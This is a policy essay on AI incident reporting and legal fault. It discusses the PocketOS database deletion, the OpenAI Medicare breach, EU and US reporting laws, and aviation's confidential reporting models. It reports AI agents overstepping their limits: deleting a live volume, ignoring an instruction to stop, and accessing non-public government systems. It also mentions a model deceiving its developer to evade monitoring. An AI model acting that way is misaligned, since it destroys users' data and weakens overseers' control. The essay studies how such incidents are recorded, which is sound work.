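The gap about the token probably matters most. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments, and that nothing warned PocketOS that a token for web domains could also delete live data. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers several levels of access, including tokens limited to one project, but conceded that the process didn't make it obvious which to choose. The easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. PocketOS was careless if Crane saw a clear choice and picked the broadest option, but more of the fault belongs to Railway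 if the narrower options were hard to find. A screenshot of the token creation page from the day Crane used it would largely settle this. Somebody should save one before the page changes, since Railway has said it will look at the design again.

The missing rules matter because it is not entirely clear that the agent disobeyed its rules. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent quoted a rule against guessing and a rule against destructive git commands. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. A sensible engineer would have understood the point of the rule, but the model's developer could argue that nobody had prohibited this deletion. Crane's description of the project rules suggests that there were other rules.

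The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Futurism cautioned that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. The agent was careless if it wrongly believed it was deleting test data, but reckless if it had seen signs that the data was live and carried on. Only its reasoning from before the deletion could help show which it was, and neither company has published that reasoning.

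The record supports a firmer finding about Railway. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through its programming interface took effect immediately. If the interface had had the same delay, PocketOS could probably have restored its data within minutes. Abdelwahab explained that automated scripts had always relied on the interface to carry out commands immediately. That is not a strong reason for the difference, because a script can treat a volume as deleted while Railway keeps a copy. Railway had built the safeguard before the incident, so it isn't hindsight to ask why the interface lacked it. The company added it there within the week.

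Early accounts can also misstate the loss. Crane believed the backups had disappeared with the volume and the latest usable copy was three months old. Railway later recovered everything, and Abdelwahab said the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. A report written on the first day would have recorded a temporary loss as permanent, though Crane's customers still spent a Saturday handing out rental cars without records of who had booked them.

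Public databases record much less than this. The AI Incident Database's entry, *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026), is two sentences long, but it mentions the broad token and the recovery. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to an agent that misinterpreted a routine task, and mentions neither Railway nor the token. Anyone who read only that summary would probably blame only the agent.

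### What the law requires

No company had to publish any of this about PocketOS, but four sets of rules require some developers to report AI incidents to a government body.

| Rules | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report | Causal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the developer | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | What went wrong and the likely cause, with root causes to follow |
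| EU code of practice for general-purpose models, Commitment 9 | Developers that signed the code and whose models pose systemic risk | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches, if the model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | The chain of events and a root cause analysis |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most computationally expensive ones | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A short, plain description; no analysis of causes |
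| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | The same as in California | 72 hours | Much the same as in California |

Sidhu and colleagues explain that California counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. Three require harm: someone is hurt after unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), someone is hurt because the developer lost control of a model, or a catastrophic risk materializes. California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries,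 or $1 billion in damage, but New York later adopted California's definition.

The PocketOS deletion would not have met California's definition and probably would not have fallen under Article 73, because a general coding tool is not normally a high-risk system. Pustozerova and colleagues add that under Article 73, a company that discovers attackers can take over its agent does not have to report the problem until it causes harm.

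The European duty to report incidents applies before the duty to keep logs. Article 73, which requires the reports, has applied since August 2, 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including logging, to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. A company might therefore have to explain an incident before the Act requires it to have the evidence. The postponed chapter also contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so companies may argue that they have nothing to report until those rules apply.

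Once the logging duty applies, companies will have to keep logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't specifically require logs to include tool calls, memory changes or delegation. Six months may also be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually. Article 73 helps protect evidence by requiring a provider to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

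None of the four collects much information about the people involved. The main duty to report falls on developers, but the deployer usually knows who granted a permission and who approved an action. The European Commission's draft template has a question about what went wrong "with the system", which encourages answers about the software. A framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, goes further. It covers whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and it includes categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. These categories are helpful for counting incidents but risky for judging them. Amazon could have ticked "human error" for its December outage without giving any detail about the permissions or the missing second approver. A form with that box should require anyone who ticks it to fill in the fields about people.

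### Late notice of the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, released to parliament in November, made it possible to see where the time went afterwards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence:

- **June 19, around 4 to 5 a.m. in eastern Australia.** An internal agent without the usual safeguards, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, fails to get non-public data from one health agency and turns to the Medicare site. It retrieves public and non-public data.
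- **By August 12.** OpenAI's security team finds and documents the breach while reviewing old training and test runs.
- **September 10.** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for security tips from the public.
- **September 11.** Staff see the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **September 15.** Services Australia confirms that the vulnerability is real.

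The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

OpenAI's email took 83 days to arrive, and the company knew about the breach for at least 29 of them. The earlier weeks raise the question of whether OpenAI was monitoring its agents properly. In the later weeks, it knew about the breach and decided to wait. OpenAI said that it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI apologized for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

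For those 83 days, Services Australia could not fix a vulnerability it didn't know about, and anyone else who found it could have used it. The agency also had no particular reason to preserve its records from June. If it deleted server logs after 60 days, for example, its independent record of the breach would have disappeared about three weeks before OpenAI's email.

That record would have been valuable because people still disagreed about what the agent had done. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived code from the website directed visitors to a part of the service that required no login. The agent may therefore have gone where the site sent it, which would put more of the responsibility on whoever configured the site. OpenAI described more intrusive actions in its email, saying the model had read internal program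 files, created a small test file, and made the server carry out instructions. Both accounts could be true of different moments in the same session. Outsiders could not check this because, at the time of Martin's article, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

### A quick first report and a fuller one later

OpenAI's reason for waiting is a real concern, since a company that reports early will get some things wrong. OpenAI's email said that a review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Later that month, iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* reported that the model had accessed them.

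The solution is to require less in the first report. Within a few days of discovering an incident, a company can usually tell the victim which system was involved, when it acted, what it touched, which logs to preserve and whom to call. The company can report this without knowing why the agent acted, and the first report should leave the cause open because people tend to keep using an early label such as "user error" even after evidence contradicts it. The report should also distinguish "we looked and found nothing" from "we have not looked yet". OpenAI has since promised immediate incident reporting, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*.

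The fuller report can then follow on a fixed schedule. The EU code requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident continues and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Companies should keep the earlier versions available. Anthropic reached different conclusions about its models in its July and September accounts of its incidents, and a reader with only the later account would not know how the company's explanation had changed.

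A report also has to reach someone who will act on it. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency then took until the following week to confirm the problem. Providing a named contact with a phone number would have taken almost no effort and saved several days.

### Privacy, trade secrets and storage

A full transcript can contain customers' emails, medical details or a company's unreleased plans. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for the public, for people who need to reproduce the incident, and for courts. They propose that public reports avoid free text and use categories broad enough to each cover many incidents, so that nobody can identify the people involved. Removing names is not enough, because people can sometimes recover identities from data that a company thought was anonymous. But broad categories would also remove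 most of what a reader needs to assign fault. "Excessive permissions" would describe both the AWS interruption and the PocketOS deletion, without indicating who had granted the permissions or what that person knew. The public version can support statistics, but investigators and courts need the details.

A report should never include a working authentication token, because a reader could use it to repeat the break-in. Pustozerova and colleagues list tokens among the things to document, but the token's identifier, creator and permissions would be enough. Crane similarly replaced the token with a placeholder when he published the deletion command.

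Companies will also want to protect trade secrets, sometimes with good reason. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker could cause an incident at a competitor so that the mandatory report exposes confidential information, and they warn that companies may report less if they fear exposure. But vehicle manufacturers have used confidentiality to hide most of their crash narratives, so an agency that accepts redactions should require the company to mark each one and let investigators read the original.

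In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing. If a customer's agent had broken into the Medicare site in June under a 30-day policy, its transcript would have been deleted before August 12. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer where agents can do more damage, for example by spending money or using someone's accounts. Because storage costs money, a company could set the period according to what each agent has permission to do, and keep logs for at least a year for any agent that can delete live data.

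### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as a deletion that an engineer cancels a minute before it runs. The EU's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses, but the AI Incident Database includes them, and some researchers want reporting them to be mandatory. Sidhu and colleagues note that no widely used system collects near misses involving AI, although other high-risk industries routinely collect theirs.

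Recording near misses makes sense because whether a mistake does damage often depends on luck. Near misses are also hard to find automatically, and an engineer who stops an agent in time may be the only one who knows anything happened. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which 38 percent of all incident reports came from people rather than automated monitors.

One objection to detailed reports is that coding agents make so many small mistakes that reporting them all would make the important ones hard to find. A company could write a full report only when the agent attempted something irreversible on a live system or acted outside its permissions, and count the other mistakes by type.

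Near misses are especially relevant to fault because they help establish what a company knew. Crane writes that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug after an agent deleted files even though the user had told it not to run anything. If that is right, Cursor's maker knew four months before the PocketOS deletion that its agent could ignore an instruction to stop. A detailed record of the earlier incident would help PocketOS's lawyers argue that Cursor's maker should have added stronger safeguards, so any company in that position has a reason not to write one.

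## Whether incident reports may be used to assign blame

When a company leaves its mistakes out of the record for fear of a lawsuit, other companies are more likely to repeat them. But if the law encourages candor by keeping incident reports out of court, victims may lose the best evidence of carelessness. Within a company, the engineer who approved a deletion may be the only person who knows why, and has little reason to explain if doing so could lead to dismissal.

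Aviation has dealt with this conflict for decades, mostly by separating the search for causes from the search for someone to blame.

### Accident investigations that leave blame to others

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, air accident investigations are for prevention, not blame. *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* (Desjardin, 2020) explains that countries must also keep these investigations separate from any proceedings about blame, and that investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator.

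Police and courts can still investigate the same accident, but Annex 13 limits what they can obtain from the safety investigators. Investigators may not release witness statements, cockpit recordings or their own analysis for other purposes unless a designated authority, often a court, decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations.

The High Court in London applied this test after a vintage jet crashed onto a road during a 2015 air show at Shoreham, killing 11 people. In *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016), the police asked for the pilot's statements to the safety investigators, film from the cockpit, and reports on test flights and the plane's mechanical state. The court released only the film. It said it was "almost inconceivable" that a court could properly release such statements, because releasing them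 would discourage people from speaking frankly. Release would also be unfair, since safety investigators can compel answers, and the police could interview the pilot themselves. The cameras were there for leisure and commercial reasons, so the judge doubted that releasing the film would stop pilots from installing them.

An agent's transcript is more like the film than the pilot's statement, because it is made at the time of the incident and developers keep it for their own purposes, such as finding bugs. Disclosure is therefore unlikely to stop them from keeping transcripts, but they might delete them sooner unless the law sets a minimum period. What an engineer tells a safety investigator afterwards is more like the pilot's statement.

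### Open facts and protected conclusions

US law treats an accident investigation's conclusions differently from its facts. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* keeps NTSB accident reports out of damages suits, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* distinguishes the Board's own report, which states the probable cause, from the investigators' factual reports, which litigants may use. If Elaine Herzberg's family had gone to trial against Uber, they could have used a factual report on when the sensors detected her, but not the Board's finding that Uber's safety culture was inadequate.

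There are good reasons to keep the NTSB's finding out of court. The NTSB does not apply a courtroom standard of proof, and jurors might simply adopt its conclusion. If the finding could decide a lawsuit, companies would also have more reason to fight the investigators than to help them.

Parties still dispute the boundary. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which one side argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation is admissible. The court still excluded the Board's report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. The rule can also help wealthy defendants. In *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991), United Airlines and General Electric, which made the plane's engines, asked a federal court to exclude the NTSB's report, which the plaintiffs wanted to use at trial to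 support claims for injuries and punitive damages.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

Regulators depend on the people who make or see dangerous mistakes to report the ones that do no harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program for such reports in 1975, after an airliner crash in Virginia killed 92 people. Pilots did not trust an agency that could also punish them, so in 1976 NASA began receiving the reports instead.

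FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes two kinds of protection. The first is confidentiality. NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved, and the FAA may not use the report to take action against them. The second is a waiver of penalties for rule violations that the FAA discovers in some other way. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their license if:

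- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, and NASA passes on reports of them with the names attached. A similar system for AI agents would cover a deletion that an engineer canceled in time, but not the loss of PocketOS's database.

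The reports can lead to quick fixes. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes a pilot flying near Las Vegas on a dark night. Air traffic control cleared the pilot to descend to 3,500 feet and then assigned a heading. The pilot had to ask at least three times before learning that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. The pilot's report was the second of its kind, and the FAA changed its procedures after NASA alerted it.

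### Whether protection leads to more reports

Denmark provides some of the clearest evidence that exposing incident reports discourages reporting. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the country's aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. Airlines complained, and by 1998 the regulator was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). Parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* explains that staff must now report incidents but can't be penalized for what they report, and that breaching the reports' confidentiality is an offense. Dekker and Laursen describe a wider pattern in which systems received many more reports after becoming confidential, while the threat of exposure in court made reporting fall sharply or stop.

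The American evidence suggests that trust in whoever receives the reports matters as much as immunity from penalties. Eisenbraun writes that reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over the reporting program from the FAA. The FAA had already offered to waive penalties, so much of the increase was probably due to the change in recipient.

In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to end the waiver, which then covered everyone involved in an incident once anyone reported it. Bond said that over two years the waiver had blocked 116 actions against airline pilots, while the FAA had completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. Pilots' groups replied that such abuse was rare. The FAA compromised by limiting the waiver to people who filed a report themselves and had no earlier violation.

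NASA received more than 5,000 reports a year before the change and 106,087 in 2023, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. More flights and easier filing probably explain some of the growth, but the figures suggest that people will report under limited protection if they trust the recipient.

Most of this evidence comes from regulators and pilots' groups with a stake in the result, and the number of reports is weak evidence of their accuracy. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports. In a 2010 case that the High Court discussed, an Ontario court upheld the release of a cockpit voice recording for a damages suit, noting that there had been no evidence that disclosure discourages candor.

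### Just culture, and who draws the line

Protection has to have limits, or a pilot could fly drunk and then file a form. Many airlines and hospitals set the limits through an approach called just culture, which treats people according to the choice they made instead of the damage that followed. For engineers who approve an agent's deletion, it might work like this:

- **Honest error.** The engineer misreads the name of the database. The company supports the engineer and makes the screen clearer.
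- **Risky choice.** The engineer approves the request without opening the script, as the whole team does by the sixtieth request of the day. The company coaches the engineer and reduces the number of requests.
- **Recklessness.** The engineer knows that the command may delete customers' only copy of their data and approves it anyway to finish early. The company disciplines the engineer.

Critics object that somebody still has to decide which category fits. The NTSB described the Tempe safety driver's distraction as both deliberate and typical, so one reader could call it recklessness and another a risky choice. The FAA's waiver raises the same difficulty, and *NASA’s potentially complicating caveat*, by lawyers for the pilots' association AOPA, is about the words "inadvertent and not deliberate". A pilot who deliberately descends to the wrong altitude after misremembering the right one has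 arguably acted both deliberately and inadvertently. Inside a company, the person choosing the category may also be the manager who designed the engineer's job.

Any system that punishes some mistakes and forgives others needs a line between them, so the objection does not justify abandoning just culture. But it is a serious problem for reporters, who must decide whether to speak before they know how someone else will classify what they did. NASA's system reduces this risk because the FAA cannot use the report to prove a violation, even if it later decides that the violation was deliberate. A company could promise never to use an engineer's own report in a disciplinary case, and have people outside the engineer's chain of command judge the conduct from other evidence.

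### The UK's inspectors for automated vehicles

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act applies the aviation model to self-driving vehicles. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving authorized vehicles to understand and reduce the risks. Their role does not include establishing blame or liability, although police and courts can still do so. The inspectors have powers to obtain evidence, which they will need because the companies hold most of the data.

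The inspectors may be less independent than Annex 13 requires of air accident investigators. The transport secretary both authorizes vehicles and appoints the inspectors, who may have to conclude that the government should not have authorized a vehicle. Much will also depend on whether people can speak to the inspectors as freely as the Shoreham pilot could speak to air accident investigators. *The Civil Aviation (Investigation of Air Accidents and Incidents) Regulations 2018* (2018) retain the court's test from that case, but they cover only aviation. The inspectors also have no role when a coding agent deletes a database.

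### Four options for AI agents

Lawmakers could treat reports on AI agents in several ways.

| Option | Victims | Reporters | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure: anyone can use the whole report | Get the facts and the company's own analysis, if it writes one | Risk having every admission used against them | Can act on everything they receive, but probably receive less |
| Confidential reporting, as at NASA | Learn little about their own case | Get the most protection as individuals | Hear about more near misses, but find it hard to check them |
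| Protected conclusions with open facts, as at the NTSB | Can use logs and transcripts, but may need an expert to interpret them | Can analyze their mistakes frankly, though the logs may still show fault | Get a franker analysis and evidence to check it against |
| Immunity in return for disclosure | May learn what happened but lose their compensation | Companies escape lawsuits; employees may still face discipline | Learn more about the companies that take part, but lose the deterrent effect of lawsuits |

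Haykel describes two American proposals for immunity. California's SB 813 would let private organizations audit and certify AI developers. Certified developers would then have a defense against claims for injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors their systems make when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use them. In return, developers would have to publish details such as the systems' known failures. The professionals would remain responsible for their own advice.

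Haykel points out that certifiers who need customers might compete by being lenient, and that an audit can be out of date within months. A possible compromise would make developers immune only from claims by customers who chose the product, so bystanders could still sue. That would protect a cyclist hit by a delivery vehicle, but not a small bookkeeping firm whose records an agent destroyed and whose contract may already allow it to recover almost nothing.

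Both proposals also give up more than the FAA does. The FAA waives only its own penalties, whereas a law that makes a developer immune from damages takes away the victim's claim. The developer would earn that immunity through audits or general documentation, which would not necessarily show a victim what happened in a particular incident.

Protecting a report's conclusions while leaving its facts open seems the best of the four options once an agent has done harm. Under full disclosure, for example, a claimant could quote to a jury Anthropic's admission that it made a mistake in training Mythos 5. If the law protected only conclusions, the claimant could still use the results of Anthropic's experiments and have an expert explain them. US courts already have a similar rule for repairs made after the harm, which a claimant generally cannot use to prove negligence. Protecting conclusions would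 mainly disadvantage victims who cannot afford an expert, so a court or regulator might have to provide one. Confidential reporting is better suited to near misses, because no victim needs the evidence.

### Whether AI companies deserve a pilot's protection

Pilots who report a mistake risk their careers, whereas a leading AI developer is a wealthy company investigating its own product, and it usually controls the evidence and the scope of the inquiry. Protecting its incident reports could help it hide an embarrassing conclusion from the people it has harmed. Companies may also leave out the worst facts, as Cruise did in its first crash reports.

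The main reply is that companies respond to legal risk too, and rich ones have lawyers who will tell their engineers to write less. Lawmakers have accepted this argument before. *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages*, a U.S. Code rule from 1910, bars the use of a railroad's own accident reports against it in a damages suit. Desjardin adds that Annex 19, the aviation treaty's rules on safety management, protects organizations as well as individuals when they report voluntarily.

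This reply supports protecting a company's analysis, but not hiding the facts or granting immunity. The railroad rule protects the report but leaves injured people free to sue with other evidence. A similar rule for AI developers could require them to report serious incidents and give victims the relevant logs and transcripts, while keeping their analysis out of damages suits. A developer that filed a false or incomplete report would lose that protection and pay a penalty.

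Engineers have a stronger claim to protection because, like pilots, they can lose their livelihoods. Dekker and Laursen write that people sometimes stay silent because they fear retribution from their immediate superiors, so engineers need somewhere outside the company to report. An independent body with no power to punish them could play NASA's role. It would have more trouble guaranteeing anonymity than NASA does, because there are few leading AI developers and a description of an unreleased model could identify the team that built it. It might have to wait for several similar reports before publishing anything about them.
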